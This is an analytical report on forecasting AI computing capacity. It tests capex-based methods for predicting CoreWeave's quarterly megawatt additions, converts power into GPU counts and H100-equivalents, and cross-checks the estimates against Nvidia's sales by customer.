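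Capex per gigawatt ranges from $16 billion to $73 billion in single quarters but is much steadier over longer periods, at about $30 billion in 2025 and $36 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Those figures are plausible for a company that rents nearly all its buildings. Epoch AI puts a hyperscaler's equipment cost at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and it cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do. At that discount, CoreWeave's equipment would have cost $27 billion to $29 billion per gigawatt in 2025. If its equipment prices then rose by 23%, as Microsoft's appear to have done, the cost in 2026 would be $34 billion to $36 billion.

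### Component prices

Rising prices also distort the split, because a dollar spent late in the year buys fewer megawatts than a dollar spent early. Dolphin Research reports that CoreWeave's component costs had risen and that the company was passing the increase on to customers. But this effect is too small to explain the third-quarter shortfall. If equipment cost 20% more in the second half of 2026 than in the first, the prediction would fall from 382 MW to about 352 MW, still far above the actual 200 MW.

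Newer chips don't explain it either. CoreWeave started running Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems across several racks during the quarter, and these cost more per watt. But even at $36 billion per gigawatt, the top of the range implied by Foxconn's estimate for Rubin racks, 200 MW would cost $7.2 billion, about half of what CoreWeave reported. At that price, the remaining $7.3 billion would pay for about another 200 MW, which matches the June capacity needed to reconcile the quarterly figures.

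### The same test on 2025

The split worked better in 2025, when CoreWeave added 490 MW and reported $14.9 billion of capex.

| Quarter of 2025 | Share of capex | Predicted addition | Actual addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 12% | 61 MW | 60 MW |
| April–June | 20% | 97 MW | 50 MW |
| July–September | 13% | 63 MW | 120 MW |
| October–December | 55% | 270 MW | 260 MW |

The errors add up to about 115 MW, compared with 275 MW for an equal split. More than half of both the year's spending and its megawatts came in the last quarter, which an equal split cannot show.

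The large errors are again in two neighbouring quarters and in opposite directions. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave spent less than its guidance but added more than twice as much power as in the second quarter. Construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion that quarter. Adding that money back raises the quarter's cost from $16 billion to $39 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that CoreWeave was again counting some power as active before it moved the equipment out of construction in progress.

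So much equipment was waiting partly because a building was late. Fortune (2025) reports that CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue guidance because a third-party data centre developer had fallen behind schedule. Once CoreWeave got access to the space, it installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs within weeks, according to Epoch AI. At about 2,080 watts each, those chips need 104 MW, or 40% of the power CoreWeave added in the fourth quarter.

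New sites are also larger than old ones, which makes the quarterly additions more uneven. CoreWeave had 51 active data centres at the end of June 2026, including eight added since January. The other 43 had supplied 850 MW at the start of the year, an average of about 20 MW each. If all 650 MW added in the first half went into the eight new sites, they averaged about 80 MW. If one site of that size had opened in early April instead of late March, the first quarter's addition would have halved, and no one could have predicted that from capex figures.

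### Repairs that use different spending figures

One obvious fix is to assume that power follows spending by a quarter. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave's presentations from early 2025 indicated a gap of about three months between buying GPUs and earning revenue from them. A forecaster could also assume that spending follows power, because the June capacity appeared in the power figures before it appeared in capex. Or they could add construction in progress back to capex, so that equipment counts when CoreWeave acquires it.

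The table tests all three versions on the five quarters for which each has data. Each column divides the 1,080 MW CoreWeave added over those quarters in proportion to a different measure of spending.

| Quarter | Actual | Equal split | Same quarter's capex | Previous quarter's capex | Next quarter's capex | Capex plus construction in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 50 MW | 216 | 109 | 93 | 50 | 87 |
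| Q3 2025 | 120 MW | 216 | 70 | 146 | 217 | 137 |
| Q4 2025 | 260 MW | 216 | 304 | 95 | 180 | 312 |
| Q1 2026 | 150 MW | 216 | 251 | 408 | 248 | 204 |
| Q2 2026 | 500 MW | 216 | 346 | 338 | 384 | 341 |
| Sum of errors | | 660 | 410 | 650 | 390 | 320 |

Assuming that power arrives a quarter after the spending makes the results much worse, about as bad as an equal split across the quarters. There is a three-month gap between buying a GPU and earning money from it, but CoreWeave's capex excludes equipment until it enters service, so shifting the figures by a quarter counts that delay twice. A one-quarter lag might still work for Amazon or Alphabet, which report capex as cash spent, but neither publishes quarterly active power to test it against.

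Using the next quarter's capex helps very little, and a forecaster would have to predict that capex first. Adding back construction in progress reduces the total error by about a fifth, mostly by correcting the estimates for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. It barely changes the estimate for the second quarter of 2026. CoreWeave already had $9.6 billion of construction in progress when that quarter began, which may have included some of the servers it switched on in June.

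The balance at the start of a quarter shows that equipment is waiting but not when the building will be ready, so it is not enough to predict how much power will arrive that quarter. The balance was nearly the same before the first quarter of 2026 ($9.4 billion) as before the second ($9.6 billion), but the additions were 150 MW in the first and 500 MW in the second.

Cash payments predict the quarterly additions less accurately than capex does. Dividing the 850 MW added in the first nine months of 2026 in proportion to cash gives 278, 232 and 341 MW. The third figure is closer to the actual 200 MW than the capex-based 402 MW, but the first two are further off than their capex-based equivalents, and the total error rises from about 480 to 540 MW. For the first half of 2025, cash gives 40 and 70 MW and capex gives 43 and 67 MW, while the actual additions were 60 and 50 MW.

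### Recalculating after every quarter

A more useful repair is to stop using the power and spending from the start of the year. After each quarter, the forecaster can apply the formula only to what remains:

> megawatts added next quarter = (year-end target − active power now) × next quarter's guided capex ÷ capex remaining in the year

In August 2026, CoreWeave had about 1,500 MW running and needed another 350 MW to reach its new target. It had already recorded $16.1 billion of capital spending, which left $18.9 billion to $22.9 billion of its full-year guidance for the second half. Its third-quarter guidance of $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion was 50% to 72% of that remainder. Applying those percentages to the 350 MW gives 176 to 251 MW for the quarter, and CoreWeave added just over 200 MW. Applying the third quarter's share of full-year guidance to the whole year's 1,000 MW instead gives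 295 to 386 MW, well above what CoreWeave added.

The next table applies this to the four quarters with enough information, using the midpoint of each guidance range. For the third quarter of 2025, it uses the guidance that Alpha Spread recorded that August: capex of $2.9 billion to $3.4 billion for the quarter and $20 billion to $23 billion for the year, and more than 900 MW by year-end.

| Quarter | Power left to add | Quarter's share of remaining capex | Forecast | Equal split of the remainder | Actual |
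|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 430 MW | 19% | 81 MW | 215 MW | 120 MW |
| Q1 2026 | 850 MW | 20% | 170 MW | 212 MW | 150 MW |
| Q2 2026 | 700 MW | 36% | 255 MW | 233 MW | 500 MW |
| Q3 2026 | 350 MW | 60% | 210 MW | 175 MW | 200 MW |

For the second quarter of 2026, the calculation uses the original guidance for the year and the capex that CoreWeave later reported. Dolphin Research notes that this capex was slightly above the guided range, so a forecast based on that range would have been even further below 500 MW.

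The recalculated forecast was closer than the equal split in all four quarters, though only barely in the second quarter of 2026. Four quarters from one company are not much evidence. The forecast for the third quarter of 2026 was also close partly because only 350 MW remained to reach the target, so no reasonable forecast could have been far off. Still, recalculating takes little effort and prevents a surprise in one quarter from carrying over into the next.

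By the last quarter of the year, all the remaining capex falls in that quarter, so the formula assigns it all the power still needed to reach the target. In November 2026, that was about 150 MW, the difference between the 1.7 GW CoreWeave had reported and the 1.85 GW it had promised. Both figures are minimums, so the actual addition could be somewhat larger or smaller.

### Revenue as a check on timing

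Active power at the end of a quarter can overstate what customers could use during the quarter. If the 500 MW that CoreWeave added in the second quarter of 2026 had arrived at a steady pace, its active power would have averaged 1,250 MW over the three months. But 300 MW didn't arrive until June, so with the rest spread over April and May, the average was about 1,180 MW.

Revenue supports the lower estimate of average active power in the second quarter, 1,180 MW. CoreWeave's first-quarter revenue was $2.08 billion on an average of about 925 MW, which is $2.25 million per megawatt. Its second-quarter revenue was $2.58 billion, which is $2.18 million per megawatt at an average of 1,180 MW and $2.06 million at 1,250 MW. The ratio for the third quarter was $2.29 million, so the June timing makes the three quarters more consistent. The ratio was also low in the last quarter of 2025, at $2.18 million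 compared with at least $2.5 million in each of the three quarters before, probably because much of that quarter's 260 MW was added late.

Revenue is less useful for forecasting power. Dina gives CoreWeave's 2026 revenue guidance as $13 billion to $13.3 billion, which leaves $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion for the last quarter. At the third quarter's revenue of $2.29 million per megawatt, CoreWeave would need to average 2,050 to 2,180 MW over the quarter, more than it expects to have running at the end of December. Higher prices are a more likely explanation for the guidance. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave's prices rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and attributes the higher guidance to prices and the mix of contracts.

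### Quarters without capex guidance

For 2027, an analyst on the August call cited a target of more than 3 GW by the end of the year. Starting from 1.85 GW, CoreWeave would have to add about 1,150 MW. Until it gives capex guidance for 2027, the only simple starting point is an equal split of about 290 MW per quarter, with a wide range around it. In 2025, CoreWeave added 53% of the year's new power in its busiest quarter and 10% in its quietest. In 2026, those shares will be about 50% and 15% if it just meets its target. Applying the lowest and highest of these shares to 1,150 MW gives a range of 115 to 610 MW for a single quarter. The busiest quarter was the fourth in 2025 and the second in 2026, so there is no seasonal pattern to narrow the range.

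## Converting megawatts into accelerators and computing power

To convert a company's added megawatts into computing power, a forecaster needs to know how much IT power each accelerator requires and its rating in H100e. Both depend on the chip generation, and companies rarely say which chips they install in their new capacity.

### Watts per GPU

An H100 by itself draws at most 700 W. CoreWeave's figures for 2024 show how much IT power each one needs once it is installed. The company had 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later, so it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW:

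> 290,000,000 W ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 W per GPU

Epoch AI treats nearly all of these GPUs as H100s or H200s, which have the same 700 W limit. Nvidia sold few of its newer Blackwell chips before the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave didn't deploy any until early 2025. The calculation also assumes that CoreWeave retired nothing during 2024.

Nvidia's specifications give almost the same result as the estimate of 1,472 W per H100. A standard H100 server draws 1,275 W per GPU, and adding the usual 14% for equipment outside the server brings this to 1,454 W. The estimate also fits CoreWeave's 2023 numbers. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs that year, which left 65 MW for new H100s. At 1,472 W each, that is enough for 44,200 H100s. Adding the 8,500 remaining older GPUs gives 52,700, close to the 53,000 that CoreWeave disclosed.

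CoreWeave stopped publishing GPU counts after 2024, so Epoch AI derives its power figures for Blackwell GPUs from specifications. For the B200, it starts with the GB200 NVL72, the rack that holds most B200s, which draws 1,833 W per GPU according to Epoch AI's documentation. Adding 14% gives 2,090 W, nearly the same as the 2,080 W used in the CoreWeave model. For the B300, the later Blackwell chip, the same method gives 1,944 W before the 14% is added and 2,216 W after, slightly below the model's 2,258 W.

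Data from two large sites give power per chip within 5% of the 2,080 W figure for the B200. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* report that Oracle would buy 400,000 GB200 chips for Stargate Abilene. Dividing the site's 824 MW of IT power by that number gives 2,060 W per chip, although the number is a reported order and not a count of installed chips. At Colossus 2, SpaceX counts about 110,000 GB200s and Epoch AI estimates 239 MW for them, or about 2,170 W each.

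### Rubin and custom chips

Nvidia's Rubin GPU draws 2,300 W by itself, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). The total IT power needed per Rubin also depends on overhead, the IT power supplied beyond the GPU's own draw. If the GPU accounts for 62% of the total, as the B300 does, each Rubin needs about 3,710 W. But overhead has barely grown in absolute terms. It was 772 W for an H100, 880 W for a B200 and 858 W for a B300. If it stays at about 860 W, each Rubin needs about 3,160 W.

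Foxconn's estimate of 3,557 Rubin racks per gigawatt falls between the two. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is 3,905 W per GPU. Foxconn probably meant facility power, and removing the 13% overhead implied by Bernstein's numbers leaves about 3,460 W. A working figure of 3,500 W therefore seems reasonable, which gives about 286,000 Rubins per gigawatt of IT power.

For Google's TPUv7, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's 960 W by about 1.7 and estimates that a gigawatt can power roughly 600,000 chips. It uses the same multiplier for Nvidia's GB200 racks, so the multiplier may not be quite right for Google's systems. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, describes Anthropic's commitment to one million TPUs as "1-plus GW", which could mean as little as 1,000 W per chip and would leave almost nothing for the rest of the server. If Epoch AI's figure is right, a million chips need about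 1.7 GW, and a forecaster who assumed a million chips per gigawatt would overestimate the number of TPUs by two thirds.

The table compares the chips for which both power and rated speed are available. The B300 has the same H100e rating as the B200 because Epoch AI groups the two in its model of Anthropic's compute.

| Accelerator | IT power per chip | Chips per GW | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
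|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,472 W | 679,000 | 1.00 | 679 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 1,148,000 | 0.66 | 754 |
| B300 | 2,258 W | 443,000 | 2.53 | 1,120 |
| B200 | 2,080 W | 481,000 | 2.53 | 1,216 |
| TPUv7 | about 1,670 W | 600,000 | 2.32 | about 1,400 |

Google's mix is already shifting to chips newer than the TPUv7. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 TPUs, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, or 2.5 each. That average is above the TPUv7's 2.32, which suggests that some were a newer model. Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply TPUs, started shipping the TPU 8i that quarter, and Broadcom's chief executive said the chip performs at least as well as Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Forecasters also need the new chip's power draw to include it in a power-based forecast.

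Epoch AI estimates facility power for the world's whole stock of chips by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5. This is less accurate for a single generation. At a peak PUE of 1.4, an H100 needs about 2,060 W of facility power, but the multiplier gives 1,750 W. For a B300, it gives 3,500 W instead of about 3,160 W.

### Mixed generations

Most fleets contain several generations. If a forecaster knows each type's share of the chips, the calculation is:

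> average watts per GPU = sum of (share of GPUs × watts for that type)
>
> number of GPUs = IT power ÷ average watts per GPU

CoreWeave added about 850 MW in the first nine months of 2026. If it used all of that for B300s, at 2,258 W each, it installed about 376,000 GPUs. If half were H100s and half were B300s, the average would be 1,865 W per GPU and the total would be about 456,000 GPUs.

In that mixed case, the H100s make up half the chips but use only 39% of the power. Assigning half the megawatts to each type would overcount the H100s and lower the estimate of computing power by 5%. Epoch AI therefore weights Nvidia's sales mix by IT power before dividing a company's megawatts among chip types.

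| What fills 850 MW | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 577,000 | 0.58 million |
| Equal numbers of H100s and B300s | 456,000 | 0.80 million |
| B300s | 376,000 | 0.95 million |
| B200s | 409,000 | 1.03 million |
| TPUv7s | 510,000 | 1.19 million |

The H100 fleet has the most accelerators but the least computing power, so a chip count is of little use without the chip generation. Choosing between Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell changes the estimated computing power by 65% to 80%, while choosing between the two Blackwell chips changes it by less than 10%.

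The mix of Nvidia chips bought in 2026 is a smaller source of error than the 2025 mix was. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The mix will matter more again once companies install Rubin in large numbers.

### Deployment lag

CoreWeave doesn't publish its chip mix, so Epoch AI assumes it buys the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China. The deployment lag determines which quarter's sales to use. With a lag of one quarter, the chips CoreWeave switched on between April and June come from Nvidia's sales between January and March. With a lag of 0.4 quarters and a steady pace of installation, 40% of a quarter's new chips come from the previous quarter's sales and 60% from the same quarter's.

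Epoch AI uses a lag of one quarter for the first half of 2025, based partly on product launches. Nvidia first earned significant B200 revenue in the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave made GB200 racks generally available in February 2025. B300 sales began in the second quarter of 2025, and CoreWeave deployed its first GB300 racks in July.

Epoch AI then shortens the lag to 0.8 quarters for July to September and 0.4 quarters, about five weeks, for October to December. Its reasons are that idle GPUs are expensive and that CoreWeave needed just a few weeks to fill a building that had opened late.

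The quick installation is weak evidence for a short lag. The lag starts when CoreWeave bought the GPUs, but the installation time covers only the period after the building was ready. If the GPUs arrived on the original schedule, they sat unused until the building was ready, and the delay lengthened the lag.

CoreWeave also had $9.4 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025. That balance can include much more than GPUs, but if a third of it was GPUs costing $30,000 to $40,000 each, the company had roughly 80,000 to 100,000 GPUs not yet in service. It evidently held billions of dollars of assets before they earned anything, despite the cost of idle chips.

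A longer lag lowers the estimate of computing power because it means the same megawatts are running older chips. In Epoch AI's model of OpenAI, the lag ranges from half a quarter to two quarters, and this uncertainty alone can move H100e per megawatt to between 0.83 and 1.16 times the central value. Estimates for 2025 are especially sensitive to the lag because Nvidia was switching from Hopper to Blackwell that year.

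### CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025

CoreWeave added 490 MW in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity holds about 247,000 GPUs, which brings the running fleet to approximately 497,000 GPUs and 781,000 H100e. Subtracting the roughly 249,000 GPUs from earlier years, counted as one H100e each, leaves about 532,000 H100e for the 2025 additions, or an average of 2.15 per GPU. About three quarters of the new GPUs must therefore have been Blackwells and the rest Hoppers.

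Epoch AI adds 79,000 GPUs, about 40% of the next quarter's additions, to account for those CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on. This brings its estimate to approximately 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100 equivalents.

Adding 79,000 to 497,000 gives 576,000, not 520,000. The 79,000 appears to be the whole first quarter's addition, since the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for that quarter, about 172 MW, would power roughly 79,000 Blackwells. Taking 40% of that gives 32,000. Epoch AI's totals imply somewhat less, with the GPU count rising by 23,000 and computing power by 71,000 H100e, equivalent to 28,000 Blackwells.

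A five-week lag therefore implies an inventory of 23,000 to 32,000 GPUs. The inventory would be the full 79,000 if CoreWeave bought its chips a whole quarter ahead, which the construction in progress makes plausible. These GPUs belong in an estimate of what CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025, but not in an estimate of what it could run.

### Simulated ranges

Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by running its CoreWeave model 10,000 times (a Monte Carlo simulation). Each run used random values for Nvidia's unit sales, the deployment lag, and the share of IT power that goes to the GPU in B200 and B300 systems. The ranges below cover the middle 90% of the results.

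| Estimate for the end of 2025 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs added in 2025 | about 247,000 | 237,000–258,000 |
| H100e added in 2025 | about 532,000 | 508,000–556,000 |
| H100e in the running fleet | 781,000 | 758,000–805,000 |
| GPUs including inventory | 520,000 | 507,000–534,000 |
| H100e including inventory | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 |

The range for CoreWeave's running fleet is only about 3% either side of the median, compared with more than 25% for OpenAI. CoreWeave's range should be narrower because it discloses more, but part of the difference arises because the simulation holds some inputs fixed, such as the 1,472 W for Hoppers and the assumption that CoreWeave's power figures refer to IT power.

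It also assumes that CoreWeave's chip mix follows Nvidia's sales, but Epoch AI notes that some neoclouds get priority access to new chips. If every GPU that CoreWeave added in 2025 was a Blackwell, the 490 MW would hold about 228,000 GPUs, or 576,000 H100e, which is above the simulated range. If the longer lags in the OpenAI model reduced CoreWeave's additions by the same 17%, those additions would total about 440,000 H100e. A range of 690,000 to 825,000 H100e for the running fleet would cover both cases and is easier to defend than 758,000 to 805,000.

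### The revenue check

Epoch AI checked the estimate by calculating how much rent the fleet should have earned. It assumed $2 an hour for each H100 or H200, $3 for each Blackwell, 80% utilisation and new GPUs coming online at a steady rate within each quarter. The result was $4.93 billion for 2025, with a 90% range of $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

Most of the implied revenue comes from GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed. The 241,000 to 250,000 GPUs it had at the end of 2024 would earn $3.4 billion to $3.5 billion over a full year at these prices. About $1.5 billion comes from the 2025 additions, which Epoch AI had to estimate. Utilisation of 85% instead of 80% would raise the total to $5.24 billion, so a modest change in one assumption can shift the estimate by more than the gap between it and actual revenue.

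The check also provides almost no information about the chip mix, because revenue per megawatt is similar across GPU models. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a megawatt of H100s generates $9.5 million a year, compared with $10.1 million for B200s and $9.3 million for B300s. If all the GPUs added in 2025 had been H100s, the implied revenue would have been nearly the same, but the additions would have provided only 333,000 H100e, 37% less than Epoch AI's estimate.

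### The Abilene check

Epoch AI also compared CoreWeave with Stargate Abilene. It estimated Abilene's capacity at 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. Applying that ratio to CoreWeave's 850 MW gives 734,000 H100e, only 6% below the model's 781,000.

The two should not match so closely. Abilene uses GB200 systems, while about half of CoreWeave's GPUs date from before 2025. An all-GB200 site should have about 1,210 H100e per megawatt (2.53 ÷ 0.00209). The model gives nearly 1,090 for CoreWeave's 2025 additions even though they include some Hoppers, so 864 is much too low for a site with no Hoppers.

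The 590 MW figure is probably Abilene's facility power. At 2.53 H100e per GPU, 510,000 H100e is about 202,000 GPUs. At 2,090 W each, these need 421 MW of IT power, or 590 MW of facility power at the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI uses for this type of data centre. Epoch AI's site records also list only 412 MW of IT power at Abilene at the end of June, with four buildings running.

At the corrected ratio of 1,210 H100e per megawatt, CoreWeave's 850 MW would hold 1.03 million H100e, about a third more than the model's estimate. The ratio applies only to Blackwells, so it doesn't justify raising the estimate. The model's Blackwell additions come to roughly 1,180 H100e per megawatt, slightly below 1,210 because some are B300s.

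Even this corrected comparison is weak support, because Epoch AI uses the same chip specifications for both estimates. The reported chip orders and counts at Abilene and Colossus 2 are better evidence, since they don't depend on Epoch AI's estimate of watts per GPU. They support the conversion from megawatts to Blackwells, but not the estimate that three quarters of CoreWeave's new GPUs were Blackwells.

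The estimate of CoreWeave's computing power depends on the ratio applied to its 2026 additions. At 1,120 H100e per megawatt, the 850 MW it added by the end of September provides about 950,000 H100e and brings the running fleet to 1.73 million. If the new GPUs were all B200s, the total would be 1.81 million. Using 864 per megawatt, the efficiency of an older, mixed fleet, would understate the total at 1.52 million.

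### Computing power for AI agents

A megawatt of B300s has 1.65 times the rated computing power of a megawatt of H200s. The difference can be much larger when the chips run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 rack served up to 20 times as many simultaneous agents per megawatt as the H200 in a test with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The rating counts arithmetic operations, but a model serving an agent often has to wait for data. For each small piece of text it generates, it reads its parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory. In long conversations, that record may not fit in the GPU's fast memory, and the system then has to move parts of it to slower storage, as SemiAnalysis explains. Memory and the connections between chips can therefore matter more than 8-bit operations per second. The GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs closely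 enough to share this work, compared with eight in a typical H200 server.

Older benchmarks didn't measure much of this because they used artificial requests of fixed length. The testing firm Artificial Analysis instead replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can handle per megawatt while each still responds quickly enough. NVIDIA's result comes from this benchmark.

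NVIDIA's "up to" figures are still best cases. On a different agent benchmark, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 outperforms the H200 by up to 15 times for one model and up to 80 times for another. It also reports that Vera Rubin can deliver up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt at 160 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each user. Gains this large probably depend on choosing a speed that the older system can barely reach, so a forecaster shouldn't apply them to a whole fleet.

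Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, offers a more useful correction, an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies this index to chip sales and finds that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100e would have underestimated agent capacity at the end of that year by over two fifths, even if every megawatt and chip count had been correct.

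## Checking the estimate against chip makers' sales

Companies cannot install more accelerators than chip makers sell. Once a forecaster has inferred every company's purchases from its capex, the total should fit within the sales that chip makers report:

> purchases inferred from capex ≤ chip makers' sales + chips already in stock

Nvidia's sales matter most for this check because its chips account for over 60% of all AI computing power in Epoch AI's chip sales data. Google's and Amazon's chips make up much of the remainder.

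### What Nvidia sold in 2026

NVIDIA reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this and all other customers, including neoclouds, accounted for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing.

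| Nvidia's quarter | Data centre revenue | Hyperscalers | Other customers | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | $75bn | $43bn | $32bn | 57% |
| May–July 2026 | $89bn | $49bn | $40bn | 55% |
| August–October 2026 | $108bn | $60bn | $48bn | 56% |
| November 2026–January 2027 (outlook) | about $121bn | about $68bn | about $53bn | 56% (assumed) |

The first row is calculated backwards from the growth rates in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The last row applies the previous quarter's revenue mix to Nvidia's outlook for total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

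On these figures, hyperscalers will buy about $220 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in its fiscal 2027. That year ends a month after calendar 2026, and replacing January 2027 with January 2026 gives a calendar-year figure of about $210 billion. This assumes that Nvidia's hyperscale category covers the usual five companies.

Revenue of $130 billion would be 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the new quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would rise only 4%. But NVIDIA's outlooks have been low. It forecast $108 billion for the August to October quarter, and revenue was 7% higher at $115.8 billion. A year earlier, it forecast $65 billion, and revenue was $68.1 billion.

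Even Nvidia had trouble predicting which customers would drive its growth. In August, it expected the next quarter's growth to come mainly from customers other than hyperscalers, but sales to hyperscalers grew by 23% and sales to other customers by 18%.

### Dividing Nvidia's revenue among the hyperscalers

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to individual hyperscalers, so Epoch AI estimated them for 2025. It put the total at about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue, based on Nvidia's own comments. It then divided that total among the companies using analysts' estimates, and corrected the split using trends in capex.

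Nvidia put the hyperscalers' share of its sales at about half in both the first half of 2025 and the quarter ending January 2026, but the earlier figure apparently excluded Meta and the later one included it. If Meta bought a tenth or more of the total in the earlier period, the five companies together accounted for about 60% of sales then, and their share has since fallen.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Alphabet for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia counted chips instead, and estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 in 2024, more than twice as many as the second-largest buyer, Meta, which bought 224,000. Epoch AI averaged the two sources and divided by 88%, the data centre business's typical share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Dividing by 88% converts Microsoft's 19% of total revenue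 to about 21% of data centre revenue.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Alphabet | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had a combined share of 37% in 2024, and Oracle had less than 8%, so the four cloud companies had less than 45%. Nvidia's comments put their combined share at about 50% for most of 2025, so Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle for that year. The four still total only 46% or 47%, partly because the new shares are annual averages and the combined share was lower in the last quarter.

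Oracle's share has the least evidence behind it. Its capex was about half of Meta's, which suggests 6%, but Epoch AI raised the estimate to 7% to 8% because Oracle spends so little of its capex on buildings. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of 2025. Stargate Abilene had about 250,000 H100e by September. Half of Oracle's chips could plausibly have gone there, since Abilene serves OpenAI, Oracle's largest cloud customer.

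### Why Meta's share went up

If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's capex would have shrunk. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by about two thirds that year, but Meta's capex grew by more than four fifths:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data centre revenue (February–January) | $115bn | $194bn |
| Meta's capex | $39bn | $72bn |
| Nvidia's part of Meta's capex if Meta's share is 11% | 32% | 30% |
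| Nvidia's part of Meta's capex if Meta's share is 13% | | 35% |

Epoch AI thought a decline was implausible because AI was presumably driving the growth in Meta's capex, so it raised the share to about 13%. Meta's plan to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024 also points to a share above 11%. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of them that year, so Meta would have bought 12.5% if it carried out the plan.

The correction is reasonable but not certain. A 12% share would have kept Nvidia's part of Meta's capex at 32%, so a 13% share requires that part to have grown. But Meta was preparing its Prometheus and Hyperion sites in 2025, so land and buildings could have taken a larger part of the budget for a year.

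The correction also makes the check less independent. It uses capex to help set Meta's share, so that share can't separately confirm an estimate based on Meta's capex. Nvidia's total revenue doesn't have this problem.

### Adjusting for hyperscalers' discounts

A share of Nvidia's revenue is slightly different from a share of its chips, because large customers pay less per chip. Let *p* be the full price, *d* the hyperscalers' discount and *h* their share of sales. A hyperscaler pays *p*(1 − *d*), and the average price across all customers is:

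> average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price gives the number of chips a hyperscaler gets per dollar, relative to the average:

> adjustment = p(1 − hd) ÷ p(1 − d) = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

Epoch AI takes its discount range of 5% to 10% from SemiAnalysis's comparison of what hyperscalers and neoclouds pay for servers. With *h* at 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06. Multiplying Microsoft's 21% share of revenue by either factor gives about 22% of the chips.

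In this formula, *h* is the hyperscalers' share of chips, but Nvidia reports their share of revenue. Correcting for that only changes 1.056 to 1.053. Raising *h* to the 56% of late 2026 also makes little difference, as the adjustment becomes 1.02 to 1.05.

### Estimating purchases directly from capex

Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates how much of each company's capex went to Nvidia, without using analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's sales. For 2025, the model put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue (about $21 billion) and Microsoft at about 18% (about $35 billion). The shares in the table give $25 billion and $41 billion.

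Both direct estimates are about 15% lower than the analysts' figures. Epoch AI regards them as consistent, which is fair given how rough both methods are, but the direct estimate for Meta does not support raising its share to 13%. Any model of this kind also has to assume what share of capex goes to AI. Epoch AI has left a full model for later work and made direct estimates only for these two companies.

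### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Microsoft and Meta buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so their capex and Nvidia's sales largely reflect the same purchases. Amazon and Google split their budgets between Nvidia's chips and chips they design themselves, and that split could change without affecting their total capex.

The table estimates the difference for August to October 2026. It divides Nvidia's $60.1 billion of hyperscale revenue among the companies in proportion to the 2025 shares, then subtracts each company's portion from the AI equipment implied by its capex for July to September. Meta's figure is a quarter of its full-year estimate.

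| Company | AI equipment implied by capex | Purchases from Nvidia | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $25–31bn | $21bn | $4–9bn |
| Meta | $15–22bn | $13bn | $2–9bn |
| Alphabet | $23–29bn | $9bn | $14–20bn |
| Amazon | $26–41bn | $9bn | $17–32bn |

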